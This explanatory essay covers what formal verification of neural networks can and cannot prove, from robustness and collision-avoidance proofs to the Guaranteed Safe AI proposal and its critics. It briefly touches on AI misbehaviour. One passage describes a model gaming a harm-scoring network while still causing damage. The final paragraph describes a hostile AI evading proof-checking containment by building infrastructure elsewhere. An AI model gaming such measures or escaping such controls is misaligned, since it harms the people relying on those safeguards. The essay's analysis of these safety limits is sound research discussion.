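SOS certificates can also become very large. For 100 variables and monomials up to degree 2, the Gram matrix has about 13 million distinct entries. The checker has to expand the polynomials, which is straightforward, and confirm that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. An exact factorisation can confirm this, but its fractions can grow longer and longer, so comparing the smallest eigenvalue with the error is usually more practical for a matrix of this size.

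Case-split proofs are easier to check in parallel than Gram matrix certificates because each leaf is a separate calculation. If one leaf fails, the rest of the proof remains valid, and the engineer knows which case still needs a proof. A negative eigenvalue in a Gram matrix invalidates the whole certificate and usually doesn't show which inputs are responsible.

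## What a proved formula says about a deployed system

A checked proof settles whether a formula is true. The formula describes a network, a set of inputs and sometimes a plant, and someone still has to show that the real system matches this description. For a program that contains a network, Cordeiro and colleagues divide the work into three steps:

1. Prove a property of the network alone.
2. Show that the property carries over when the software turns real quantities into the network's inputs, and its outputs back into decisions.
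3. Show that this makes the whole program safe.

Verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN do only step 1. The table shows what remains for four typical claims.

| Claim | Can it be a formula? | Who writes it | What a correct proof leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This classifier keeps its label within a small distance of this input | Yes | Whoever picks the input and the distance | Whether the label is right, other kinds of change, all other inputs |
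| This collision-avoidance network obeys a stated rule everywhere | Yes | The system's engineers | Sensor error, the software around the network, whether the rule is enough |
| This controlled vehicle stays safe for all time | Yes, given equations for the vehicle | A control engineer, usually with a theorem prover | Errors in the equations, sensor error, states outside the invariant |
| This language model will not help cause harm | Not at present | Nobody yet, for lack of an agreed definition of harm | What people do with the answers |

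### A label near one input

A robustness property can be stated without describing the world, because the formula only compares output scores on a small region around one input. It doesn't check whether the label at the centre of that region is correct, so a network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can still be proved robust around that input.

The region also leaves out many changes that happen in practice. Moving a camera slightly can shift the edge of a black area by one pixel, which changes some pixels from 0 to 1, but a proof for ε = 8/255 only covers changes of up to about 0.03. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy differed by 6% once the comparison included the whole image pipeline, including camera noise and processing. No one can write a formula for "every image this car's camera will capture", so engineers usually prove robustness around images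 they already have.

In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) ran into these limits with a program that looks for faults in a satellite's reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn it. The program estimates friction from sensor readings, condenses the estimates into histograms and passes these to two small networks, each with one hidden layer of 10 neurons. Marabou can always return an answer for networks of this size, and each query had only 60 variables.

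To verify the whole program, the researchers needed to know which histograms a noisy set of readings might produce. No tool they knew of could compute this, because the processing code is in Python and does complex calculations. They therefore added noise to each set of readings ten times, computed the ten histograms, and took the lowest and highest value of each bar. Marabou then checked every histogram between these limits. Using 100 noisy copies instead of 10 widened the limits by only about 2% and took roughly nine times as long.

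Real noise can produce a histogram outside the limits, so a proof for this region does not guarantee robustness to the noise. The region also contains histograms that no readings can produce. If a histogram has two bars and each ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, the limits allow both to be 0.6, although relative frequencies must add up to 1. A counterexample may therefore be a histogram that could never occur. Marabou's exact answers about the networks were therefore only evidence about the satellite.

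That evidence still showed that rescaling the readings by more than 2% strongly affected which urgency level the networks assigned to a fault, but that they were fairly robust at detecting whether there was a fault at all.

### A rule for every reading

The ACAS Xu rule about an intruder directly ahead applies to sensor readings, which can be wrong. Suppose the rule must hold whenever the true distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, and the sensor can be off by 50 feet. The proof then has to cover every reading from 1,450 to 1,850 feet.

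The rule may also be too weak. It only forbids the advisory "clear of conflict", so a network that always advises a strong left turn satisfies it.

Errors in the software around the network can also keep a proof from applying to the deployed system. The vertical collision-avoidance system that Teuber and colleagues checked uses a separate network for each previous advisory. If the program loads the wrong network, a proof about the correct one doesn't cover the system's output.

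Encoding inputs as numbers can cause false alarms. The software may encode "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, while the verifier also allows every value in between, because treating 0 and 1 as separate cases slows the search. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a value such as 0.97 means nothing. A proof over the whole interval is still valid because it covers 0 and 1, but the verifier may report a counterexample at 0.97, an input that can never occur.

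### A vehicle that stays safe

Claims about all future time depend on the plant's equations. The cruise control proof assumes that full braking slows the approach at a rate of 100. If the gap is 3.2 and the car is closing in at 25, stopping takes 25²/200 = 3.125, so the car stops just in time. If worn brakes slow the approach at a rate of only 80, stopping takes 25²/160 = 3.9 and the car crashes, even though every proof is correct.

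An engineer can avoid this by proving the claim for the weakest brakes the car might have, but the car must then keep larger gaps. This works when the engineer knows the form of the equations and is uncertain only about some of the constants. Many plants have no complete equations, only simulation code and measurements.

Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, prove stability for such plants. They can measure ẋ = f(x) at any state they choose, but don't know f. What they need instead is an upper bound L on its Lipschitz constant. If a measurement at x̄ gives ȳ, then for every state x within a distance r of x̄,

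V̇(x) ≤ ∇V(x)·ȳ + |∇V(x)|·L·r

The last term is the error bound. If the right-hand side is negative throughout the region, V falls there whatever the unknown f is.

In the earlier example, ẋ = −x + x³ with V = x², suppose the engineer knows only that L = 1.5 for |x| ≤ 0.9. Measuring ẋ at x = 0.5 gives −0.375. Since 0.375/1.5 = 0.25, ẋ is negative and V falls everywhere within 0.25 of that point. At x = 0.05, ẋ is about −0.05, which guarantees its sign only within 0.033. The samples must therefore get closer together near the equilibrium, and no finite number of them can cover every point up to it, so this proof also leaves out a small region around the equilibrium.

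Uneven sampling requires far fewer samples. An earlier method that spaced its samples evenly needed 9 million for an oscillator with two state variables. Hsieh and colleagues add samples only where the verifier cannot yet prove that V falls. They needed a few thousand for systems with two or three state variables, and in the best case less than 0.01% as many as the earlier method.

A learned plant model enters the proof in much the same way. If a network f̂ predicts ẋ with an error of at most e, then

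V̇(x) ≤ ∇V(x)·f̂(x) + |∇V(x)|·e

and a verifier can check the right-hand side. The error acts like the outside force w in the earlier example, so one can prove only that the state ends up close to the equilibrium.

Each proof's conclusion holds for the plant only if its bound, L or e, is correct. Testing finitely many states cannot establish either bound, because the plant could behave differently between the tested states. The bound has to come from other knowledge, such as the greatest force a motor can exert. Hsieh and colleagues assume that someone supplies L.

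### A language model that does no harm

Some claims about language models can be written as formulas, such as the claim that for every prompt in a given set, the most likely next token is not "yes". Claims about harm are different because harm depends on what happens after the model answers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) distinguishes properties that relate inputs to outputs from properties that relate inputs to outcomes, and only the second kind requires a model of the world.

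Whether a chatbot's advice turns out to be harmful, for example, can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but verifying this would take a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network.

A substitute measure, such as a second network that scores answers for harm, is easy to put into a formula. But a model trained or asked to achieve something difficult may produce answers that score well and still do damage. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

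Even if a claim had a clear formula, the size of a large language model would make it hard to prove. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved every property of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only some properties of two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters each. Kimi K2, a language model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as the image classifier and 13 million times as many as either transformer. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their leading models.

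Text inputs are also harder to enclose than pixels. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens. A verifier could cover them all with one box around the vectors that represent the tokens, but nearly every point in that box would correspond to no text.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want mathematical guarantees for powerful AI despite these obstacles. Their proposal has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the specification is met or bounds the probability of violating it. The AI can remain a black box because the verifier can check each output instead of the weights.

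Human behaviour is too complex to predict exactly, so the world model can include a set of possible human actions, all of which the verifier must cover. Like a relaxation, this is sound if the set contains everything people might do, but it can reject safe answers if the set also contains things they would never do. If the model allows any use of an answer, hardly any useful answer will pass.

According to the proposal, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that makes ten decisions per second makes about 315 million in a year. For a 99% guarantee over that year, ε has to be below about 3 in 100 billion, which a better verifier cannot establish.

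Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the plan will fail because of the world model and the data it needs. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that it was free of certain kinds of internal bugs. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

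Biology is harder still. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Dickson therefore doubts that anyone will soon prove that a DNA synthesis machine cannot produce something harmful. Even with such a proof, a buyer would need to know that their machine matches the one the proof describes. Users of a chatbot on a remote server cannot check this.

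One reply to Dickson is that Dalrymple and colleagues made a less ambitious claim than the one Dickson attacked. They proposed synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This claim is much more realistic because comparing an order with a list of known sequences doesn't require simulating a body, but it doesn't cover pathogens that are not on the list.

Steve Omohundro co-wrote another of the proposals that Dickson's essay criticises. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, he replies that physicists already know the laws behind everyday events and that engineers can design systems so that proofs about them are possible. Another participant agrees that this could work for a program's own behaviour, but asks how to prove that a program never sends a series of harmless-looking requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. The specification would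 have to cover every way the rest of the world can break, and neither faster solvers nor complete physics would provide such a specification.

In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young writes that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental. One of Young's arguments is that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete. NP-completeness alone is weak evidence, because verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete and tools still settle many queries quickly.

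Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. The first reply is sound, but the second is less convincing because a safety proof has to cover every plan, whereas an attacker needs only one that works.

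### What became of the proposal

Dalrymple led Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It aimed to show that AI could run systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. This demonstration was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

The programme's plans have since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains the decision not to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the project, since general models would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann writes that timely international agreement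 on gatekeepers has become less likely.

ARIA says it made the change because AI advanced faster than it had projected. It doesn't say that physical systems proved too hard to model, so the change is not direct evidence for Dickson's view. But Ammann agrees with Dickson that the difficulty will be in the specifications and assumptions. Ammann argues that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on these, and people have to understand and audit them. Ammann also lists as an open problem how an outsider can tell that a proof is about the system in question.

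AI can help with some of that work. Kabra and colleagues built a GPT-5 system that helped with safe families of actions, but people still wrote the plant models.

### Proofs about code and proofs about weights

Proofs about ordinary software now take much less effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small programs that normally test the libraries on random inputs. They show that each program exits without a crash, memory error or failed assertion on every input under 64 MB, on a modelled RISC-V processor running Linux.

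Proofs that a software library does not crash also have gaps. They do not cover larger inputs, functions that the test programs never call, or the same library compiled for a laptop's processor, which is a different program. But "does not crash" means the same thing for every library, and defining it requires no model of society or biology. Programmers also build software from functions that each have a purpose, so a proof can proceed function by function.

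The code that runs a neural network is mostly a series of matrix multiplications, and the weights determine what the network does. A proof that a chatbot's software never crashes would therefore hold whether the model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent or explains it in detail.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that, even for ordinary code, the bottleneck is now choosing a good model and specification, because proofs take less effort than before. They discuss a case in which an Anthropic engineer had Claude translate a software kit into the proof language Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They welcome the result but note that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying this, but Ammann reaches the same conclusion.

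Researchers disagree about how much verified code would contribute to AI safety. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, favours using AI to write verified code but does not think it can replace work on the safety of AI itself. Omohundro sees verified code as a way to contain models that nobody can verify. An untrusted AI would submit a proof with each design or action, and a simple trusted program would check the proof before anything happened. Another participant in that discussion objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure elsewhere, without such a checker. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem and said that the plans for solving it require all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure.
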